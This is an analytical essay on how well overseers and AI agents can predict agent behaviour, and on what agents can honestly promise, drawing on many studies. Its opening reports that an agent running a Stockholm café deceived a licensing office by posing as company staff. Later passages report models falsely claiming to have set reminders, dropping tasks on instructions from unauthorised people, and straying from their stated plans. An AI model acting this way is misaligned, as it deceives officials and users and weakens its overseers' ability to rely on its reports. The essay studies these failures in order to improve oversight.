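A business depends on suppliers, officials and customers. The startup Andon Labs has put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and manages the staff and stock, while human baristas make the coffee. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor seating. Some of those steps needed another organisation's approval, so the agent sometimes succeeded even when it depended on others.

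Many of Mona's mistakes were in its own ordering. It bought too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit into the text the model could work with. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona also deceived the alcohol licensing department by posing as Andon Labs employees in emails, because of how it expected officials to respond.

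The café still makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). Sales seem to have fallen since the opening. The café took in $5,700 in roughly its first four weeks, or about $200 a day, and ten customers would have to spend $20 each to match that. Better ordering wouldn't fix the low sales, but we can't tell from them whether Mona misjudged its customers unless we know how many it expected.

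Andon Labs gave its agent, Luna, $100,000 and a three-year lease for the San Francisco shop. Less than two weeks after the shop opened in April 2026, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By then, Luna had hired staff but had also made mistakes with schedules and orders. In *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Backlund, one of the founders, said that Luna "can do all of those tasks individually" but that making a profit may need something more strategic.

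In September, about five months after the shop opened, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described it as having no customers and losing money fast. Luna's forecast was almost certainly wrong. Luna gave no probability, and one miss can't show how well calibrated an agent is. But the forecast depended mostly on whether people would come in and buy things, and the founders had judged that better than Luna had.

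## Can overseers predict an agent better than it predicts itself?

Overseers can often forecast an agent's success better than the agent can, as Luna's founders could, if they know how it has done on similar tasks. In the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, using a model's average success rate as the forecast for every task would have been more accurate than the model's own forecasts. Without such a record, people predict agents rather poorly, and even a good record may not cover a new situation.

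### What a record is worth

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on questions that eight models had answered, their answers, and whether each answer was right. Qwen3-8B then judged the answers of Qwen3-32B, a larger model that wasn't among the eight. Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence. Training on all eight records also worked better than training a separate predictor on each, so an overseer who has just started using an agent may be able to learn from the records of other agents.

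Xiao and colleagues found little evidence that models predict their own correctness better than other models can. After training, Llama 3 70B predicted from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, with 77.6% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. These similar scores are less informative than they seem, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

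A model may also have some self-knowledge even when an outside predictor does just as well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's. The two kinds of classifier usually did about equally well, but models get mostly the same questions right, so one model's activity is a good guide to another's success. On questions where the models differed, classifiers using the model's own activity did modestly better on factual questions and no better on mathematics. A model may therefore have some private information about whether it remembers a fact, but apparently not about whether its reasoning will work.

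Overseers who predict an agent's success from its track record need a record on similar tasks. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) recommends that developers look up an agent's success rate on problems of similar difficulty, not its overall rate. Even a record on tasks about the same subject may not be enough, because *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same dataset. It also found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were relatively unreliable.

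An overseer may also know the other people involved. A colleague who remembers that the last staff party stained the hall's carpet can guess that the manager will refuse, but the agent can't unless somebody tells it about the stain. None of these studies measured how much this knowledge improves a forecast.

### What people expect from agents

Overseers often lack the time and attention to use the information available to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents produce more text than people can follow, and that repeated requests for approval wear down people's attention. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This is risky, because Oota and colleagues' agents often departed from their plans.

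Some people misjudge even how an agent will interpret a request. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some users typed only the first step of a task, expecting to give the next one later, but the agents treated that step as the whole task.

People also tend to judge a model as they would a person. A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier ones. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found that people applied this rule to AI on standardised mathematics questions, even though it didn't hold there. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the rule may now work better or worse.

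Overseers may even mispredict their own involvement. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, novices seemed to overestimate how involved they would be when they delegated work to AI, while experts judged this accurately or underestimated it. A manager who says "I'll check everything the agent sends" is also predicting their own behavior, and the agent's safety may depend on whether that prediction is right.

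The closest thing to a human forecast of an outcome that depends on other people comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters predicted what share of participants in a trial would complete a set of laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with help from language models would succeed, and 5% did. For those with only the internet, the forecast was 12%, and 7% succeeded. The forecasters were too optimistic about both groups, but much more so about the one with AI.

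None of these studies had people forecast both an agent's own steps and outcomes that others decide, so we don't know whether overseers predict the steps or the outcomes better.

### Do an agent's explanations help?

An agent's explanation of why it chose one hall may help us predict its next choice. If it says it chose on price, we can predict that it will switch if a cheaper hall becomes available. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help with this kind of prediction.

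In one of their tasks, a model read a description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then saw a similar patient, who differed in at most two respects, and predicted what the first model would say. It made this prediction once knowing only the first model's original answer, and once with the explanation as well. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

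normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

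| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were consistently more useful than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The Gemma models had an advantage even though they don't reason before answering, so the advantage doesn't always come from drawing on that reasoning.

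Similarity could also explain the result, as Song and colleagues argued about self-prediction. A model's explanation will tend to fit its own way of judging cases even if it never inspects itself, so an explanation from a very similar model might have worked just as well. The advantage is also small, since another model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. An overseer could therefore get most of the benefit without asking the agent.

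Some explanations mislead the predicting models. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on which model was being predicted, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. But it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

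Training a model to explain itself doesn't reliably help overseers predict it. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the conversation, predicted the effects of changes to the prompt about as well as models trained to predict themselves. Giving it tools to read a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions.

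People may gain more confidence than accuracy from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Arguments can also make people worse at judging whether a model is right. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw a model's arguments as well as its answer had a worse average Brier score (0.376) than those who saw no arguments (0.329).

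### Training a forecaster on past behaviour

An overseer could train a program to predict a model's later behaviour from its reasoning, instead of reading an explanation. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) did this for two small reasoning models in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*. They ran each model ten times on every question, and again with parts of the question removed. Their forecaster then had to predict from a single run how often the model would repeat its answer and which parts, if removed, would change it.

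For one of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, these are the correlations between the forecasts and what happened:

| What the forecaster predicted | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model would repeat its answer | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Which missing parts would change the answer | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Claude and GPT read the same run but had no training on the model's past behaviour. When the other small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, read its own reasoning, it did substantially worse than the trained forecaster and worse than Claude and GPT.

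Here the outside forecasters clearly predicted the models better than the models predicted themselves. But each forecaster began as a copy of the model it was predicting, and a version that started from random settings did worse. An overseer who rents a model through a company's website usually can't copy it.

The forecasters also needed relevant records. When Levy and colleagues tested them on a kind of question they hadn't trained on, the correlations for repeated answers fell to between 0.01 and 0.24. Further training on the new questions raised the correlations to between 0.19 and 0.54. Both forecasts concerned answers to self-contained questions, so the method may not work for an agent's actions over a long task.

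### What past behaviour can't settle

More data of the same kind won't always help. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what an agent's behaviour in one setting can prove about its choices in another. Their assumptions favour the observer:

- The agent has a model of cause and effect, and always chooses what this model rates best.
- In the familiar setting, it is right about the effects of each choice.
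- The observer can measure what the agent is trying to achieve, and knows the results of every available choice in that setting.

Even then, the agent's next choice may be impossible to predict. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar setting, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. B works for all of them and A for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third.

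Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. B may not be the better choice, even though it looks like it, because the 60% may differ from the rest in ways nobody recorded, such as fitness. Nobody has seen how the 60% respond to A or B once their blood pressure is healthy, so B might work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere between 20% and 80%. Two agents could therefore hold different beliefs that both fit everything the observer has seen. An agent that believes A works for 80% and B for 40% will choose A, while one that believes B works for 80% and A for 20% will choose B.

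The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. If 90% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure and the success rates within each group were unchanged, B would work for at least 90% of patients and A for at most 55%, so the agent would certainly choose B. Similarly, a booking agent's overseer can be more confident when a new errand resembles most of the old ones.

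Watching the agent in several settings helps an observer narrow down what it might do, but more choices remain possible under weaker assumptions. The observer can't rule out any choice if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, or if it pursues a goal with no known connection to the one the observer measures. Past behaviour is also a poorer guide to how a model ordinarily acts when the model suspects that it is being tested, as Mayne and colleagues occasionally noticed in their experiments.

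These results limit what an observer can prove from behaviour alone, but an overseer can often settle for a probable answer. The overseer can also ask the agent, whose beliefs determine what it will choose. Self-prediction could be most valuable here, if agents could report those beliefs accurately. Blandfort and Pawar's results give little reason to expect that they can.

### Accounts of shared decisions

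An agent's account of a decision it shared with someone else may also be a poor guide to how it will behave next time. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave 800 agents built on Llama-3.3-70B a game that 764 people had already played. Players chose among nine places to look for food, where larger rewards came with a greater risk of attack. After 120 rounds alone, they played 60 in pairs. Each pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result, and then each player reported its own share of the credit or blame.

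Both agents and people moved towards their partners' preferences. People adjusted to their partner's latest move, but agents showed no detectable response to it.

People's and agents' accounts also differed. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences were less inclined to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was weaker for agents (−0.15). When the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were, it fell to −0.13 for people and nearly disappeared for agents (−0.04). Okada and colleagues warn that overseers who rely on agents' self-reports could be misled about how a group of agents will behave.

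The warning is sensible, but this study is weak evidence for it. The agents split responsibility equally in 74% of rounds, which left little variation to correlate. Their correlations did not differ significantly from people's, although the difference was significant in a comparison that also accounted for the partner's weight (p = 0.011). The study used a single older model, gave each agent an attitude to risk, and paired agents only with each other. Even for people, a correlation of −0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation. To predict how far an agent or a person will compromise next time, an overseer should probably look at their earlier moves.

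## What can an agent honestly promise?

Overseers can use an agent's record to forecast what it will do, but they also act on what it says it will do. If an agent writes "I'll get the hall", its overseer may stop looking for a hall. The agent's honesty depends partly on whether "I'll" expresses a decision or a forecast.

### Decisions and forecasts

The philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how speakers justify them. The sentence "I am going to fail this exam" could be either. Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* that we can find out which by asking the speaker why. A student who answers "I've failed every other one" is giving evidence, so the sentence was an estimate. A student who answers "I want to annoy my parents" is giving a reason for failing on purpose, so the sentence expressed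 an intention.

Decisions and forecasts also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe compares a shopper's list with one made by a detective who follows the shopper around. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has bought the wrong thing, while the detective has written the wrong thing down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes her as calling the shopper's kind of mistake one of performance rather than judgment. An agent's announced plan is like the shopper's list, and the log of its tool calls is like the detective's.

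An overseer can ask a booking agent why it says it will email the largest hall first. "It has step-free access" is a reason for a decision, while "I did that in nine of the last ten bookings" is evidence for a forecast. But if the agent says that the hall's manager will accept, that can only be a forecast, because the manager decides.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Suppose you are choosing between two halls and prefer the larger one. Someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if you choose the larger hall. You should be willing to pay almost $10 for it, since you can win by choosing the hall you wanted anyway. If the price you would pay measures your belief, you must be certain that you will choose the larger hall. But Levi thinks that an option you are certain not to take isn't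 open to you, so you would have nothing left to choose. He concludes that such probabilities have no useful role while you are deciding, though he doesn't object to forecasting your own actions at other times.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, had already objected that an earlier version of this argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. The bet does seem a poor measure here, because it pays you to make the forecast come true. Someone only 70% sure of choosing the large hall could still pay $9 for the bet, then choose that hall and make a dollar. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, also disagrees with Levi. He thinks you can rationally have probabilities for choosing red or white wine while you are still deciding.

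Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes someone who is certain what they will choose but still has to choose it. In the example, your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust your friend enough to believe it. You haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you will. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever you do. The adoption still depends on your decision, even though you are certain it will happen.

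This disagreement matters little for a booking agent. Even if Levi is right, the agent can forecast choices it isn't making yet, such as what it will offer after the manager replies. If Hieronymi is right, the agent can also learn from its record that it always emails the cheapest hall first, expect to do so again, and still compare the halls properly.

### Promising something you may fail to do

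It is harder to say what someone should promise when the evidence suggests they may not follow through. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler imagine that you want to run a marathon. You have an 80% chance of winning a place in a lottery and, if you win one, an 80% chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but you can't treat them the same way, because you can decide to run if you get a place. If you say you will run unless you stop wanting to, you haven't really decided to run.

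Marušić and Schwenkler think that evidence of your own weakness should affect how you prepare (you might join a training group, for instance), but that you shouldn't use it to predict whether you will run, because that is for you to decide. In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) argues that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. We can therefore sometimes believe it, and promise it responsibly, even though the evidence suggests that we may fail.

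This view is attractive partly because a stricter rule would forbid many promises that matter to people. *The Promising Puzzle* gives the examples of staying faithful, being on time and quitting smoking. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Grice thought that believing you will do something because you have decided to do it would make decisions a kind of "licensed wishful thinking".

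D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, think that a responsible person who has a significant chance of failing should usually promise only to try. If a friend with an unreliable car promises to try to pick you up at five, you know to have another way home in mind, whereas an outright promise would invite you to rely on the lift. They accept that people usually need more evidence to promise to do something than to decide to do it, because a promise deliberately invites reliance.

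In *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić tells his interviewer, Marshall, that it makes sense to promise to try when something outside your control, such as a late train, might stop you. He objects to promising to try to be faithful, because that suggests something could prevent you, when being faithful is entirely up to you.

So neither side would want an agent to promise outright that a manager will accept. They disagree about the agent's own steps, and here D'Cruz and Kalef's rule seems better for agents. Marušić is mainly interested in temptations that a person can resist. The agents in Liu and Gabriel's simulated week often missed the moment to act, and more determination wouldn't have helped. They were more like the person in another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, who intends to post the bills on the way to work but knows they are forgetful and doesn't believe they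 will. An agent in this position can honestly say that it intends to follow up, but it shouldn't say "I will" to someone who will rely on it.

An agent can often avoid the problem if it first makes itself more likely to keep the promise. For example, it can set a reminder instead of promising to try to remember.

### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists have studied commitments between programs since well before language models. Tang and colleagues combine the accounts of Munindar Singh (1999) and of Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti (2004) into a six-part definition of a commitment. Suppose an agent tells Priya, who organises the staff party, "Once finance approves the budget, I'll email the hall by noon on Friday." The agent is the debtor, Priya is the creditor, and the email is the action the agent owes her. Finance's approval is the condition that makes the action due,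 and the deadline sets how long the agent has to act. The sixth part is the release, which is whatever would free the agent from the commitment, such as Priya calling off the party.

Vague promises leave some of these parts out. If the agent says "I'll keep on top of it", Priya can't tell what it owes her or when she should start to worry.

The debtor also has to be the one making the promise. Tang and colleagues cite Fornara and Colombetti for the principle that an agent can't directly commit another agent. If the booking agent tells Priya that finance will approve the price by Tuesday, finance doesn't owe her anything, because it hasn't agreed. The agent can ask finance for a decision by Tuesday, and finance can then make its own commitment.

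Mark Burgess's promise theory, which he developed to describe networks of computers without central control, similarly lets each agent make promises only about its own behaviour. But while a promise in Singh's account creates an obligation to the creditor, in Burgess's it declares an intention, and whoever hears it has to judge how far to rely on it. Burgess also treats giving and accepting as separate promises, so a hall's promise to host the party achieves little until the company promises to use the hall.

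An overseer needs both ideas. Priya should judge the promise by the agent's record, as Burgess's account suggests, but she also needs to know what the agent owes her and that she is the one who can release it from the promise.

### Effort and results

People sometimes promise results that partly depend on others, and contract law has to determine what they owe when they fail. The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules for business contracts, distinguish a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts (Article 5.1.4). Someone with a duty of best efforts has to try as hard as a reasonable person of the same kind would in the same circumstances.

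Under Article 5.1.5, the factors that help decide which duty applies include the wording of the obligation, the contract's price and other terms, how much risk is normally involved in achieving the result, and how far the other party can influence performance.

We can apply the same factors to an agent, even though its promises to an overseer aren't usually contracts. A promise to pay a deposit by Friday looks like a promise of a specific result, because the agent needs only a working payment tool and enough money. A promise to get a manager to accept looks more like a promise of best efforts, because managers often refuse. "The other party" here is the overseer, Priya, because the agent made its promise to her. If she has to approve the price and takes a week, she can't fairly blame the agent for missing Friday's deadline.

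For the same reason, "I'll do my best" is a fair promise about the manager's answer, but too weak for a deposit that the agent could pay now.

### Promises that no tool can keep

Sometimes an agent can't do even what it promises to do itself. Tang and colleagues call a promise of later action an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. They distinguish three ways this can happen:

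- The agent lacks the ability. For example, it promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
- The agent won't be running at the right time. It promises a reminder tomorrow, but it runs only when the user writes and has no scheduler.
- Someone else has to act, and the agent can't pass the job on. It says that a colleague will call back, but has no way to tell any colleague.

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises. Users asked for reminders, news when something happened, a call from staff, something to arrive later, or for the model to remember a fact next time. The models answered in five setups. One had no tools, one had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the other three added either a scheduler, a memory or a way to hand work to human staff.

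Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and the prompt didn't explain when they would run. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in another 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. It usually told users that it couldn't do what they wanted, or explained how they could do it themselves.

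The gap between 45.9% and 4.4% is large, but neither figure is exact. Sol judged every model's replies, including its own. Human annotators disagreed with some of the failures it found in the open models. If all such disputed failures were false alarms, the open models' rate could be as low as 31.5%.

The failure rate also depends on the requests. When the researchers included a second version of the test, in which the models played customer-service agents, the open models failed on 51.7% of requests written from templates, 26.2% of those adapted from voice commands, and 12.0% of those adapted from customer-support messages. Requests to remember something for next time had the highest failure rate, at 82.0% of responses.

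Empty commitments were once rare in ordinary use because people seldom asked chatbots to do things later. In logs from 2023 and 2024, the automatic checker flagged 2.7 per 1,000 replies from models without tools. Most were false alarms, and after a human check the researchers put the rate at about 0.4 per 1,000. The rate could be higher now that people ask agents to follow up on things.

The models promised action by a colleague or a team in 27.3% of their commitments when they acted as customer-service agents for an energy company, compared with 1.3% when they acted as general assistants without tools. They failed less often overall in the customer-service role, but speaking for an organisation seems to have made them readier to promise what its staff would do.

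Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open models. The simplest was to add a few facts to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." Another was to instruct the models to call the right tool immediately or admit that the task was impossible. The most demanding was to run the checker on every reply and have the model rewrite any that failed.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Rise in needless refusals with a scheduler |
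|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts about when the model runs | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points |
| Instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points |

A needless refusal is turning down a request that the model had the tools to carry out. The facts helped when the model had no tools, but made no real difference once it had a scheduler. The instructions made the models turn down reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting did best here, although it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points when the model had a memory tool.

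Rewriting has another drawback that the table doesn't show. The model could change its words but couldn't call any more tools. If it had promised a reminder without setting one, the new reply would be honest, but the user would still have no reminder. When the model has a reminder tool, it would be better to send it back to set the reminder.

### Who can cancel a promise?

An agent that makes a promise it can keep also has to know when the promise no longer applies. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, using a simulated workplace chat. A team member, whom we'll call Alice, asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. The agent promises to do it, and later someone tries to cancel the request.

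Under the researchers' rule, only Alice, someone she has asked to decide for her, or someone authorised by the operator's policy can release the agent. Alice's manager can't do so by default, because seniority alone isn't enough. If a colleague reports that Alice has cancelled, the agent should ask her. Anyone can supply a fact, though, so if a colleague says the room is closed on Friday, the agent should check whether it is.

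Wei and colleagues wrote 1,440 episodes and reported results for 1,080 of them, having used the rest to develop the test. These are the results for six models when the prompt didn't say who could cancel:

| Model | Acted after Alice herself cancelled | Dropped the task without asking Alice, after a colleague or bot tried to cancel | Dropped the task when nobody had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 18% | 8% |
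| Gemma-4-12B | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8% | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The last column matters because a model that often fails to act will seem to obey anyone who cancels. Llama dropped the task about as often when nobody had said anything as when someone had cancelled. Some of these failures came from a faulty task, in which Alice asked for an announcement without supplying its text.

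The smaller Qwen model typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. The larger one kept track of the conversation but let almost anyone cancel. When a colleague directly told it not to go ahead, it dropped the task 89% of the time. Sol did so 83% of the time in the same situation, and always obeyed Alice's manager. When a colleague only hinted that the task was unnecessary, Sol usually asked Alice.

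Most models also let a colleague revive a promise that Alice had cancelled. When the colleague said to go ahead after all, five of the six models went ahead in at least 67% of cases, while the sixth, Sol, did so in 8%.

Adding a paragraph about who could cancel the task mostly stopped the larger models from accepting cancellations from the wrong people. When a colleague, a manager or a bot tried to cancel, Sol dropped the task without asking in only 1% of cases. But the paragraph didn't help Qwen3.5-9B keep track of Alice's cancellations, and the model still acted in 75% of the cases where she had cancelled.

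Wei and colleagues then had every model except Sol keep a written list of its promises and update it when something changed. With the list, the models carried out fewer cancelled tasks. But without the paragraph, they recorded 42% to 85% of cancellations by people with no authority as genuine. With both the list and the paragraph, GPT-6-Luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone. The smaller open models improved less, and Qwen3.5-9B reached only 48%.

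The open models and Luna ran without reasoning, and Sol used little, so current agents may do better with more reasoning. Reasoning made two of the smaller models less likely to carry out a cancelled task, but more likely to obey someone who had no right to cancel it.

These mistakes change what Alice can infer from a promise. If an agent will drop a task whenever anyone tells it to, "I'll book the room" means "I'll book the room unless somebody objects". Alice would want to know that before relying on the promise.

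### Rewriting a promise

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, lists doing what you say you will do as an example of good professional conduct. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about how it expects itself and other AIs to behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked models to express their confidence honestly, normally in words, and to give a number if a user or developer wanted one. An agent that follows these rules still has to work out which parts of a task it can promise.

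Suppose the booking agent is about to tell Priya, "I'll have the hall booked by Wednesday, and I'll let you know as soon as it's confirmed." The manager may say no, so the agent can't promise the booking. It can't promise to tell her immediately either, unless something will start it running when the reply arrives. A better message would be:

> I emailed the hall at 10:05 this morning. I think there's about a 60% chance that the manager will accept by noon on Wednesday. I've scheduled a check for then, and I'll tell you the result even if there's no reply. If we don't have a yes, I'll email the other two halls on your list that afternoon.

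The agent has already sent the request, so Priya can check the Sent folder instead of relying on a promise. She can't learn from the folder how the recipient will respond, so the agent forecasts the reply separately.

If the agent has records of similar requests, it can start its 60% estimate from the share that succeeded. This would probably be safer than relying on its own impression, since models have often been overconfident about their own work. If it has no records, it should say that the number is a rough guess, because an exact-looking figure could make Priya trust the forecast more than she should.

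With a date, Priya knows when to step in. Because the agent has promised to report even if there is no news, she will know that something has gone wrong if she hears nothing by Wednesday afternoon. The scheduled check gives the agent the means to keep this promise, although the scheduler could still fail or someone could switch the agent off.

She learns from the fallback what will happen after a refusal, and has time to object. For example, she may know that one of the other halls is too small. The fallback also commits the agent to something it can do, unlike another promise to "sort something out".

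Most messages don't need all of this. If Priya asks the agent to correct a typo, it should correct it and tell her. The longer form is useful when she might otherwise turn down another hall or send out eighty invitations.

### Can careful wording become an excuse?

If an agent gives a 60% chance that a manager will accept, Priya can't show from one booking that the forecast was wrong, because either answer is consistent with it. Over a hundred similar forecasts, however, about sixty managers should accept. If only thirty-five do, the agent has been giving its overseers false confidence, and they can hold that against it.

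Agents could also protect themselves by giving low forecasts. If overseers complain only when they are disappointed, an agent that always says 30% will look more reliable than one that honestly says 60%. Scoring forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better, removes this advantage. When the true chance is 60%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.24, while a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.33. The overseer has to keep scores for this to work, which is a burden for someone who uses an agent only occasionally.

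A different kind of evasion is to hedge about something the agent could just do. D'Cruz and Kalef, who defend promising to try, give the example of a car salesman. You leave a small deposit on Friday, and he promises to try to hold the car until Monday. Since holding a car normally takes little effort, he is suggesting an obstacle that probably doesn't exist. An agent does the same if it gives an 80% chance of submitting a form it could submit now. It should submit the form or explain what is stopping it.

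Even an accurate prediction of one's own failure can serve as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses an example by Stephen White in which Pierre has learned a friend's secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now to impress people. In another version, he reveals it now because he expects that he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would do much more harm. His prediction about himself is much the same in both versions, but Hieronymi thinks he acts wrongly in the first because he uses his weakness to justify doing what he ought not to do, whereas in the second he uses it to limit the damage.

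An agent that knows it tends to forget follow-ups might only warn Priya about this, or it might schedule the follow-up. If it has no scheduler, it should warn her early enough for her to set a reminder herself. The warning then helps the agent meet its responsibility to her, because she can act on it.

The forecast also covers only the manager's decision, and the agent remains responsible for the quality of its request. If the manager refuses because the email left out the date, the agent can't excuse itself by saying it gave a 40% chance of failure. Priya can apply the best-efforts standard by asking what a competent assistant would have done, such as including the date, checking the address and ringing after two days without a reply.

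But the objection is right that honest odds may not be enough for someone who needs a result. If eighty people are coming on Friday, Priya may want somebody to bear the cost if there is no hall. The agent normally can't, because it has no money of its own. The company that runs it could promise to give her a refund or pay for a more expensive venue. It could make that promise even with a 60% forecast, just as an insurer can promise to pay for fire damage without predicting whether there will be a fire. The agent should relay such a guarantee only if the company has authorised it.
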